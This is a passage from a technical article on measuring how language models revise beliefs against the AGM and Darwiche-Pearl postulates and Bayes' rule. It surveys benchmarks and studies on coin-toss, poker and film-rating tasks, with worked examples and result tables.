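The Darwiche-Pearl postulates, C1 to C4, compare two histories, so each item needs two copies of the model. Copy A gets both messages in order, and copy B gets only the later one.

| Postulate | Earlier message (copy A only) | Later message (both copies) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The gate is open. | The gate is open and the alarm is off. | The copies differ on any question |
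| C2 | The alarm is off. | The alarm is on. | The copies differ on any question, for example if only copy B still says that the parcel is in the hall |
| C3 | The lamp is lit. | The gate is open. | Copy B says that the lamp is lit, but copy A doesn't |
| C4 | The dog is asleep. | The alarm is off. | Copy B doesn't deny that the dog is asleep, but copy A does |

The C2 item is a restore item. *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) quotes a similar example from Darwiche and Pearl. An observer meets a lady who sounds smart and looks rich, and believes she is both. The observer would still think her rich if she turned out not to be smart. The observer then gets evidence that she isn't smart, and later learns that this evidence was false. It would be strange for the observer to stop believing that she is rich, but the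 AGM postulates allow it. C2 forbids it, because the final beliefs must be the same as if the observer had only heard that the lady is smart, which the observer already believed.

A series of revisions can reveal differences that a single revision can't, but if two epistemic states have the same belief set K, a later message has to contradict a belief in K to separate them. If a message p is compatible with K, Inclusion and Vacuity together require K + p as the result in both states. The alibi separated the two detectives because it contradicted their shared belief that suspect 2 was guilty. Degrees of belief are easier to separate. A single further head moved Ann's estimate more than Ben's, although it contradicted nothing.

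Another example from Darwiche and Pearl helps show which revision rule an agent follows. Someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. As it comes closer, she sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and tells her that it is a mammal. She should presumably still believe that it is red, since its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. However, C1 to C4 allow her to lose that belief. Under natural revision, learning that the animal is red only makes red birds the most plausible possibility. Red mammals remain as plausible as mammals of other colours, so when she learns that the animal is a mammal, she no longer has an opinion about its colour.

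Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher proposed a stronger postulate, Independence, to rule this out:

If B(S ∘ q) doesn't imply ¬p, then B((S ∘ p) ∘ q) implies p.

Under Independence, an agent who learns p and then q must still believe p if learning q alone would have left p possible. Independence implies both C3 and C4. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) notes that lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy it and that natural revision doesn't. Liberatore describes restrained revision as full trust in the new information in the most plausible situations and very weak trust elsewhere. In practice, it breaks ties in favour of the new information but doesn't overturn earlier rankings. The detective's ranking of the suspects had no ties, so restrained revision gives the same result there as natural revision.

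| Rule | Is the animal red? | Culprit after suspect 2 is cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | Can't tell | Suspect 1 |
| Restrained revision | Yes | Suspect 1 |
| Lexicographic revision | Yes | Suspect 4 |

A tester can identify the rule from the two items together, but not from either one alone. A language model may not follow any of the three rules consistently, so the tester needs many items with the same structure and different content. If the answers vary across these items, the content is affecting them.

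### What *AGM-Bench* found

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests models on Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality, Preservation and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates. Seven models worked through its 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity. All seven satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. In a series of revisions, they kept retracted information, an inertia described in the abstract as severe, and also gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't logically affect. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from January 2025 and no longer at the frontier, so the results may not apply to current systems.

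The high rates on Success and Consistency are weak evidence of good revision, because a model that just repeats the latest message would also achieve them.

Inclusion requires that K * p contain nothing outside K + p. If p contradicts K, then K + p is inconsistent and contains every sentence, so no answer can violate the postulate. A model can therefore truly violate Inclusion only when p is compatible with K, by adding a belief that doesn't follow from K and p together, such as concluding from the open gate that the dog has got out. The benchmark's abstract describes Inclusion as "minimal change", which would more naturally also cover losing too many earlier beliefs. Anyone using the Inclusion result to fix a model needs to know whether the model added unsupported beliefs or lost earlier ones.

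A model can also appear to violate Inclusion because it uses background knowledge that isn't in the prompt. If a message says that Nadia is a nurse, a model may conclude that she works in a hospital. The stated premises don't support that conclusion, but it may be a reasonable inference from everything the model believes about nurses. Invented words avoid this problem, since a model that reads "Nadia is a blicket" has no background knowledge about blickets to add.

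Preservation is a different requirement in *AGM-Bench* than in classical theory. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes that Preservation is another name for Vacuity, which protects old beliefs only when the new information is compatible with all of them. *AGM-Bench* lists Vacuity separately and defines Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs, which should hold even after a contradiction. This is close to Parikh's relevance condition. Suppose K consists of two parts that share no basic facts, and p concerns only the facts in one part. If L′ is the set of sentences about all the other facts, the condition says that

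(K * p) ∩ L′ = K ∩ L′,

so the agent neither loses nor gains beliefs there. The AGM postulates alone don't require this.

### Two standards that conflict

The party example showed that C2 conflicts with the relevance condition. Two messages after the parcel prompt turn this conflict into a test item:

1. The clock is not slow, and the parcel is in the hall.
2. The parcel is not in the hall.

The relevance condition requires the answer "no" to the question "Is the clock slow?", because the parcel's location has no bearing on the clock. But C2 requires "yes", because copy B was never given the information that the clock was right.

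Aravanis and colleagues proved that, for any beliefs that split into unrelated parts, there is an epistemic state in which the relevance condition clashes with each of the four Darwiche-Pearl postulates, not just C2. For C2, every epistemic state with such beliefs has some message that produces the clash. A benchmark that scores both standards, as *AGM-Bench* does, has to leave out items where they clash, or no agent can get full marks.

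This affects what *AGM-Bench* calls "collateral damage", the loss of beliefs that the new evidence didn't logically affect. Forgetting that the animal was red is collateral damage, but it violates none of C1 to C4. In other cases, as with Bob at the party, C2 even requires it. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, give an extreme example of this, in which an agent with no opinions learns a trillion facts as one long conjunction, then learns that one of them is false and loses all the others. Anyone who pastes a long document into a conversation and later corrects one sentence would consider that a failure.

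Their solution is to let an agent revise by a set of sentences as well as by a single sentence. Learning {a, b} leads to the same beliefs as learning "a and b", but it also prepares the agent to keep a if b turns out to be false, unless the agent has reason to think the two are connected, as with a couple who go to parties together. Test writers can use this distinction by presenting the same facts once as a single sentence and once as a numbered list, then contradicting one of the facts. If a model keeps more of the other facts after the list than after the sentence, the format has changed its disposition to revise without changing its initial beliefs.

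*AGM-Bench* also finds that models retain retracted information in a series, but this finding depends on how the retraction is worded. "The alarm is on after all" contradicts the earlier message, so C2 applies. "Disregard the message about the alarm" only withdraws it, which is a contraction. None of the four postulates applies to contraction, and the correct answer may depend on the dispute over Recovery.

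On the benchmark, reasoning-trained models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also did better on single revisions than standard chat models but got worse faster over a series. If errors simply accumulated, the more accurate models would get worse more slowly. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step, and has to get every step right, succeeds 77% of the time over five steps, a drop of 18 points. At 85% per step, success falls to 44%, a drop of 41 points. So the finding may point to a real weakness in how reasoning-trained models carry beliefs forward. Or the chat models may have started closer to guessing, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Restating the correct current beliefs just before the last message would help locate the errors, because if a model then answers correctly, its errors came from the earlier steps.

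### Reasonable violations

A model can violate a postulate without reasoning badly. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) raises a similar problem for theorists' proposed counterexamples, arguing that it is often unclear whether they refute a postulate or only misapply the theory.

Extensionality is easy to misapply. "He took the medicine and fell ill" and "He fell ill and took the medicine" are equivalent in classical logic, where the order of a conjunction doesn't matter. In English, the order suggests which event came first, so only the first sentence suggests that the medicine made him ill. A model that answers differently in the two cases is responding correctly to this difference, and a test that treats the sentences as the same information is mistaken.

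Success has exceptions too, since an agent may reasonably reject a message that is wildly implausible or contradicts itself. Messages about the model's own beliefs are also a problem. Accepting the first half of "The alarm is off, and you don't believe that it is" makes the second half false. Camargo points out that AGM doesn't deal with information that becomes true through the revision. Test items for Success should therefore avoid all three kinds of message.

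The postulates for a series of revisions are no more reliable as a standard than those for a single revision. Aravanis and colleagues cite published counterexamples to each of C1 to C4, although not everyone accepts them. For example, *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* calls the intuition behind one case against C2 "alleged".

A violation is much better evidence of a mistake when the competing standards agree on the answer. In the example where the alarm was reported off and then on again, they agree that the parcel should be back in the hall and that the clock should have been slow throughout. They disagree about the clock in the two-message example above, so a model's answer there shows which standard it follows, and neither answer should count as an error.

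## Comparing changes in stated probability with Bayes' rule

The parcel tests allowed only the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell", so they could show whether a model changed its answer but not how much its confidence changed. When a model gives a probability, Bayes' rule determines whether and how far that probability should move. To apply the rule, a tester needs the prior and two *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

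Researchers can calculate the likelihoods for fair dice or a shuffled pack of cards, look them up for medical tests with published error rates, or state them in the test item. Nobody knows the likelihoods for a newspaper article or a friend's account of a quarrel, and two sensible people could disagree about how far such evidence should change their estimates.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that a machine part is cracked. A scanner beeps for 80% of cracked parts and 20% of sound ones, and it beeps for this part. By Bayes' rule,

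P(cracked | beep) = (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

If the model now reports 0.45, it has moved in the right direction but not far enough. Log-odds, given by the function logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) from Smolin and Wilder's equation, show how much of the distance it covered. On this scale, Bayes' rule becomes an addition:

logit(posterior) = logit(prior) + ln(P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false))

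Under Bayes' rule, the beep should raise the log odds by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, whatever the prior was. The model's log odds rose from −0.85 to −0.20, an increase of 0.65, which is 47% of the increase that Bayes' rule requires.

| Reported after the beep | Share of the required distance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −39% | Wrong direction |
| 0.30 | 0% | No change |
| 0.45 | 47% | Too small |
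| 0.63 | 100% | As Bayes' rule requires |
| 0.80 | 161% | Too large |

Measuring the change as a difference in probability would make the same evidence look weaker when the prior is near 0 or 1. If the prior were 0.90, the beep would raise it to only 0.97, a change of 0.07 instead of 0.33. Log-odds, in contrast, exaggerate small differences near 0 and 1. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is 2.3 units, which is larger than the change the beep should produce, yet a model might take that step just by rounding differently. Priors away from the extremes are therefore best. Hold items need a different measure because irrelevant evidence requires no movement, and calculating a share of the required movement would mean dividing by zero. For those items, testers can report the movement itself.

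Bayes' rule also applies to some restore items. If the operator says that the scanner was stuck and would have beeped for any part, the beep is no longer evidence about the part, and the model's answer should return to 0.30.

The prior alone determines how much Bayes' rule requires a probability to change only when the likelihoods are fixed. If a coin's bias is unknown, as it is for Ann and Ben, the required change also depends on how much evidence the prediction is based on.

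### An ideal observer or the model's own numbers

One way to apply Bayes' rule is to compare the model's answer with that of an ideal observer, which uses the true prior and likelihoods. This checks whether the model's answer is right, but it doesn't separate errors in the prior from errors in the update. Suppose a test item states that 30% of parts are cracked and that a beep is four times as likely for a cracked part as for a sound one. After a beep, the ideal observer's probability that the part is cracked is 0.63. A model that starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.80 seems to have overreacted, but its only error is in the prior, because 0.80 is exactly what Bayes' rule requires from a prior of 0.50.

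The other method uses the model's own prior and likelihoods. In separate copies of the conversation, the tester asks how likely a crack is, how likely a beep would be from a cracked part, and how likely it would be from a sound one. In another copy, the tester reports a beep, asks again for the probability of a crack, and compares the answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. A model that wrongly thinks the scanner beeps equally often for both kinds of part would pass if it stayed at 0.30.

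A model's probabilities can also be incoherent before it gets any evidence. A model that assigns 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, as in the Brier score example, should be willing to pay 1.20 for two bets that together always return 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in forecasting questions, then follows models through games such as Twenty Questions, where each answer should change their beliefs.

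In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used an external observer to compare two ways of training a model. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The observer assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, and updates these probabilities after each choice. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the observer's recommendations, including those that turned out wrong, and another on the user's choices. On new cases, the first version agreed with the observer 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

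The two versions also made different mistakes. When the first version disagreed with the observer, it gave the observer's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. The second version gave them 48% and 26%. A score based only on the chosen flight would have missed this difference. The first version's beliefs about the user, as read by probes, were also closer to the observer's. But within the models, a better match in those beliefs didn't predict a better match in the probabilities for the three flights, so testers can't reliably infer one from the other.

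### Why the average future belief must equal the present one

Bayes' rule also restricts what a model can expect to believe later. Before the scan, the chance of a beep is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38. A beep should raise the probability of a crack to 0.63, and silence should lower it to 0.06/0.62, or 0.10. The expected posterior is

0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30,

which equals the prior. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. The reason is simple: someone who expects her probability to go up tomorrow already has grounds to raise it today. Single updates can be large, but nobody should be able to predict their direction on average.

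A model that reports 0.45 after a beep and 0.10 after silence fails this check, because its average answer is 0.23. Its estimates fall on average even though silence is no more common than the model should have expected.

Passing the check proves much less. A model that always gives 0.30 passes, and so does one that gives 0.45 after a beep and 0.21 after silence. A longer test can expose the second model's error. It gives 0.45 after one beep, but 63% of parts that set off a beep are cracked. Even if the model updated perfectly on a second, independent scan of those parts, its average answer would rise from 0.45 to 0.51.

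The average also has to use the right probabilities for the evidence. If half of the parts are cracked, the scanner beeps half of the time, and a model that starts at 0.30 and updates perfectly will give revised probabilities that average 0.36. A drift measured on real data can therefore come from a bad prior.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, got around this by letting models generate the evidence themselves. They showed a model 50 coin tosses, for example, and had it continue the sequence. Invented tosses contain no news about the coin, so the chance of heads should on average be the same at the start of the continuation as at the end:

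P(toss n + 1 is heads | first n tosses) = P(toss n + k is heads | first n tosses)

The models, which included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, mostly passed when they continued for 25 tosses. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data described patients in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

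The failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than the others. As Falck and colleagues point out, a model may stray from the task at any step and start writing something else. If the chance were 1% per toss, this would happen in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses and 63% of those of 100, so the failures over shorter continuations are harder to explain this way.

### When noise looks like overreaction

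A later paper, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), applies the martingale check to evidence from outside the model. Five frontier models chose experiments from seven datasets in chemistry and protein design. After each batch of results, another language model read the choosing model's reasoning and estimated the probability that model gave to each option being the best.

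Researchers measured the slope of changes in a model's stated probability against its earlier stated probability. For an ideal reasoner, this slope is zero. A negative slope means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which suggests that the model gives new data too much weight. A positive slope suggests that the model holds on to its earlier view.

Measurement noise alone can produce a negative slope. If one reading is too high, the next will probably be lower, even if the belief hasn't changed. Suppose true beliefs vary across claims with a standard deviation of 0.20, each reading adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, and no belief changes. The expected slope is −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2, which looks like overreaction. A simple precaution is to measure the prior twice, using one reading to calculate the change and the other to predict it, so that the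 same error doesn't enter both.

After correcting for this bias, Akke and colleagues still found overreaction in every model and dataset, even when they removed the chemical names from the prompt. Beliefs moved most after the first batch of data. A second measure, which compares how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell, gave the same result. Akke and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by He and colleagues, in which models that kept reasoning without new data drifted back towards their first opinions.

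The updates themselves may not have been at fault. A model with overconfident opinions about chemistry would have to give up many of them after seeing data, so it would show a negative slope even if it weighed the data perfectly. Asking the models to estimate how likely each result was before they saw it would help distinguish overconfidence from faulty updating.

### From coin tosses to film ratings

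*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models update in a broadly Bayesian way and mostly go wrong because they start from poor priors. All the models tested, most of them small, favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Telling them the coin's bias didn't help much, and models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Showing them a record of actual tosses moved their predictions much closer to the correct value.

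Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't fit the models' predictions well. Gupta and colleagues had to add a discount factor γ, which shrinks the weight of all earlier tosses whenever a new one arrives. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, though they call the discount slight. The weights of all the tosses can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), so a model with γ = 0.91 bases its prediction on the equivalent of at most about eleven tosses, and one with γ = 0.31 on fewer than two.

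In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested larger models and harder tasks. Their benchmark is unrelated to the one of the same name in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025). They gave evidence one message at a time to seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the first task, the models saw 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each toss, the models had to predict the next one by choosing between two letters, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave the letter for heads.

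All the models usually moved in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.50, while the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. A bad prior can't explain the overshoot. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, even a prior worth ten extra heads would give only 85/110, or 0.77.

The question may have caused the overshoot. The prompt said "Predict the next flip" and allowed only a single-letter answer, so a capable model may have picked the more likely outcome while assigning heads a probability of 0.75. Asking for the probability as a number would show whether the model's estimate was too extreme or whether the overshoot came only from having to choose a letter.

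The number of tosses per message also affected the error, although it would make no difference to an ideal observer. For the smallest Qwen model, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one toss per message, 15.3 points with ten, and 18.2 points with all hundred in one message. The prompt gave the running totals of heads and tails, so the model didn't have to count them.

In the second task, a user rates 50 films and belongs to one of four types with different tastes. The model has to identify the user's type and predict the rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues replaced titles and genres with labels, so that knowing the films wouldn't help. They compared the model's probabilities with the observer's using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. On the scale below, 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

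| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were better at working out the user's type but tended to match the observer less well on the rating. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a gap between inferring something about a user and using it to make predictions. Telling a model which type it had judged most probable helped modestly in some cases.

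Another possible explanation is that larger models put more of their probability on a single answer. This helps when predicting the user's type, which becomes nearly certain after many ratings, but not when predicting a single rating, which stays uncertain. Suppose the observer gives one to five stars the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that puts all its probability on three stars has the right average but a distance of 60. The models also had less information than the observer, because the prompt gave them each type's average rating for a film but not how widely the ratings varied. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that some gap was to be expected for this reason.

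The benchmark's other tasks, on medical urgency and quarrels posted on Reddit, have no known likelihoods and so no exact Bayesian answer. The medical task instead compares the models' answers with urgency labels in a dataset. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models misjudged 54 to 95% of the urgent cases, often calling them emergencies. Comparing answers with labels shows that the final judgement was wrong, but not which symptom the model weighted too heavily.

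### Beliefs about an opponent

In a game, the evidence is often another player's behaviour. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared these beliefs with two standards. The first was based only on counting the hands still possible given the cards, and the second also took the opponent's actions into account.

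The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the first standard, so it apparently learned little from how the opponent played. It gave weak hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% for the ideal observer. Its updates were three to six times too large and correlated only weakly (about 0.06) with those Bayes' rule required, so strong evidence changed its beliefs hardly any more than weak evidence did. The model did change its beliefs, often by too much, although Ilanyan and Jain call this pattern "belief inertia".

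Random variation in the answers could produce the same pattern, since noise makes updates look larger and weakens their correlation with the evidence. Repeating the question between actions would measure this noise. But noise wouldn't explain the low probability for weak hands, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B both by asking each model and by training a probe on its activations. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent of one of two types. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 20%, then each time the opponent plays A, the model should add ln 4 to its log-odds that the opponent is the first type.

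Sobotka and colleagues scored the updates with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between the changes in log-odds that a model makes and those that Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced this measure and found that it tends to be higher for larger and more capable models. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the updates, so a model that always makes a tenth of the required change gets a perfect score. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the model's changes against the required ones, which would be 0.1 for that model and 1 for a model that follows Bayes' rule.

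In the early rounds, the internal updates followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones. Both got worse as the games went on, but the internal ones declined faster. Their correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the simple game, and by turn 3 in a card game and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the simple game, Llama's internal updates started at about the right size and later became too small, which a test of only the first few rounds would have missed.

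A probe might do the inference itself instead of reading the model's. Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw game history, and it did little better than guessing the opponent's type, which makes it more likely that the model had made the inference. The decline is harder to interpret, because beliefs in later rounds are often close to 0 or 1, where a small error in the probe's output becomes a large error in log-odds. Restricting the comparison to rounds where the ideal belief is between 0.1 and 0.9 would show whether the decline remains.

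### When the standard assumes the wrong likelihoods

A correct update can look irrational if the tester assumes the wrong likelihoods. For example, a model might raise its probability that a part is cracked from 0.30 to 0.45 after a scanner beeps. If the scanner beeps for 80% of cracked parts and 20% of intact ones, as the tester assumes, the correct posterior is 0.63, and the model has moved only 47% of the required distance in log odds. But the model's answer is right if a beep is about 1.9 times as likely from a cracked part as from an intact one. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the correct posterior would be 0.39, and the model's answer would be closer to it than the tester's.

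The same problem arises in several of the experiments. Gupta and colleagues used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for fifty tosses and 25% for the next fifty. After about 50 heads in 100 tosses, an observer who assumes that the coin never changes gives heads a probability of 0.50, although the chance is now 0.25. A model that gives less weight to old tosses predicts the coin better than this observer does, but it counts as mistaken if the observer is the standard. In poker, a bet reveals less when the opponent bluffs more often, so a model that expects more bluffing than the observer does should learn less from each bet.

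Evidence that isn't independent causes a similar problem. Beeps from two independent scans should raise the probability of a crack from 0.30 to 0.87. If the second beep is only a recording of the first, the probability should stay at 0.63, its value after the first beep. A tester who multiplies the likelihoods as if the beeps were independent will mark that correct answer as an error.

The objection is strongest for a single update, because any move between two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 fits some pair of likelihoods. It is weaker when the same evidence appears with different priors. If a model moves from 0.30 to 0.45 because it assigns the scanner low reliability, it should also move from 0.70 to 0.82. If it moves from 0.70 to 0.95 instead, it has treated the beep as about four times as strong as in the first case, and a single estimate of the scanner's reliability can't explain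 both answers.

Testers can also ask the model for its own likelihoods. If it gives 0.8 and 0.2 but moves only from 0.30 to 0.45, its answers are inconsistent with Bayes' rule, whatever the scanner's true error rates are. If it gives likelihoods that do lead to 0.45, its answers are consistent, and only its estimate of the scanner's accuracy differs from the testers'. The same distinction matters when the evidence is a user's opinion, since Bayesian measures of sycophancy have to allow for how much the user is likely to know.

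## Measuring how much new evidence an answer is worth

The more tosses an estimate of a coin's bias is based on, the less new tosses should change it. Li and colleagues use this to measure a model's evidence weight, which is the number of tosses its old answer was worth. They give the model a belief about a coin, show it new tosses, and calculate the weight from how much its answer changes. An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses has an evidence weight of 64, and so does one who has only read how many of the 64 landed heads.

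### Telling states apart by their futures

In 1958, long before language models, Anil Nerode identified the states of automata, which are simple abstract machines, by their responses to later input. Two states are the same if no further input would lead to different responses. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a version for random processes, in which two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they lead to the same prediction of the whole future. Two histories can therefore agree about the next step and still belong to different causal states. Ann and Ben both give heads a probability of 0.50 on the next flip, but Ann gives two heads in a row a probability of 2/4 × 3/5, or 0.30, and Ben gives it 21/42 × 22/43, or 0.26.

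In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models. They had a model read a text, saved its activations, and only then chose what to ask of it, such as comparing two items or updating a stored value, so the saved state couldn't contain any hint of the request. They call the alternative continuations *forked futures*. They treat two states as equivalent if the model's output probabilities are close after every request in a fixed set. Some pairs of states had the same current answer but should lead to different responses to later requests.

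Ma and colleagues tested whether a model uses one shared internal code for different requests or a separate code for each. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a shared code gave the shortest description of the responses at about the same accuracy. The method correctly identified fourteen of sixteen small networks of known design, but it reported a shared code in one of the twelve that had none, which is above the 5% false-positive rate the researchers were willing to tolerate.

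Comparing forked futures shows whether two states differ, but not which response is correct. Li and colleagues applied the same forking method to coin tosses, where Bayes' rule gives the correct response.

### Six routes to the same belief

In each test, the model is first told that a coin has an unknown but fixed probability of heads and that the tosses are independent. The model then gets a belief about the coin in one of six ways.

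| Route | What the model gets | Correct evidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every outcome, in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The counts of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
| Reported rate | A probability of heads from a source with a stated track record | Depends on the source and on the new tosses |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Infinite |
| Steering vector | A record, plus a vector added to the activations | The same as for a real record |
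| Copied activations | A record of 8 tosses, with activations copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

The correct weight for the reported rate depends on the new evidence, because that evidence can discredit the source. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports that heads has a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that its report carries no information when it is wrong. If 4 of the next 16 tosses land heads, an ideal observer's probability that the source was right rises to 0.99. If 12 land heads, that probability falls to 0.01, so the observer almost completely disregards the report and gives the next toss a 0.72 probability of heads.

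After preparing a belief, Li and colleagues read it from the next-token probability of heads or from the model's answer to a question. The *expected-count question* is about the next hundred tosses, and the *next-toss question* is about the probability of heads on the next toss. The follow-up evidence is 16 new tosses, with either 4 or 12 heads.

The researchers ran six of the nine main models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters, on their own machines, so they could read token probabilities and change activations. The other three have 122 to 397 billion parameters and ran on outside servers. For these, the researchers averaged sampled answers, with 32 samples for each prompt about a record or summary of 64 tosses. When they used both methods on Qwen3-32B with the next-toss question, the weights agreed closely (54 and 41 from samples, 53 and 42 from token probabilities).

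### Turning a change into a number of tosses

Suppose a coin has landed heads in a proportion π of n old tosses and a proportion κ of m new ones. An observer's prior works like w₀ extra tosses, of which α₀ landed heads. For the uniform prior, w₀ is 2 and α₀ is 1. After all the tosses, the probability of heads on the next one is

p = (α₀ + nπ + mκ) / (w₀ + n + m).

This is a straight-line function of π and κ. Its slope on the old proportion is a = n/(w₀ + n + m), and its slope on the new proportion is S = m/(w₀ + n + m). Dividing one by the other gives a/S = n/m, so

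w = m · a/S = n.

The weight w of an ideal observer is therefore the number of old tosses. For a language model, Li and colleagues prepare states with several old proportions, add the new tosses, and fit the line

p = c + aπ + Sκ

to the answers. The slope a shows how much the old evidence still affects the answer, and S shows how much the new evidence does.

For an ideal observer with a uniform prior, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78/0.195, which is 64. If a model has seen the same tosses but both its slopes are 0.40, its weight is 16 × 0.40/0.40, or 16. The 64 old tosses then influence its answer only as much as 16 new ones.

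The prior cancels out because w₀ appears in both denominators. A model with a strong initial preference for heads can still get a weight of 64, so a bad prior can't explain a wrong weight. The ratio also cancels a readout's compression, its tendency to pull every probability towards 0.5. If a readout turns each probability p into 0.25 + 0.5p, the ideal observer's slopes fall to 0.39 and 0.098, but a is still four times S and the weight is still 64. Compression cancels only if it affects old and new evidence equally, so a readout that rounds to the nearest ten percent could distort the ratio.

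When the new tosses have almost no effect, S is close to zero and the weight becomes very large and unstable. In such cases, Li and colleagues report the belief as "not revised" instead of giving a number.

### Matched answers that move apart

Comparing matched states is a more direct test because it needs no fitted line. In this test, estimates from five of the six local models moved by different amounts depending on whether the model was given a record or a summary of 64 tosses. The table shows the distance between a model's average estimates after 4 and after 12 new heads, under the next-toss question.

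| Model | Record of 64 | Summary of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Ideal observer | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Qwen3-32B is the exception. Its answer moves by the correct amount in both cases, but only under this question. Under the expected-count question, the model gives the summary about five times the weight of the record.

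Estimates can move by different amounts even when the evidence weights are similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, estimates based on the summary moved 1.6 times as far as those based on the record, yet the weights are almost the same, at 21 for the record and 22 for the summary. The model's estimates follow the proportion of heads in a summary almost fully (a slope of 0.93) but follow a record only partly (0.43), so its estimates from a record vary less overall and also move less in response to new tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the weights do differ, at 32 for the record and 13 for the summary. The difference in movement matters to anyone who relies on a model's estimates, whatever causes it, but only the weight shows how the model balances old evidence against new.

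### What 64 tosses are worth

The next table gives the evidence weight of the same 64 tosses in all nine models. The correct value is 64 everywhere.

| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
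| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weights run from 20 to 53 for a record and from 9 to 151 for a summary. Llama's 25 means little because its expected-count estimate hardly followed the record. A few values are close to 64, but no model is close in every column.

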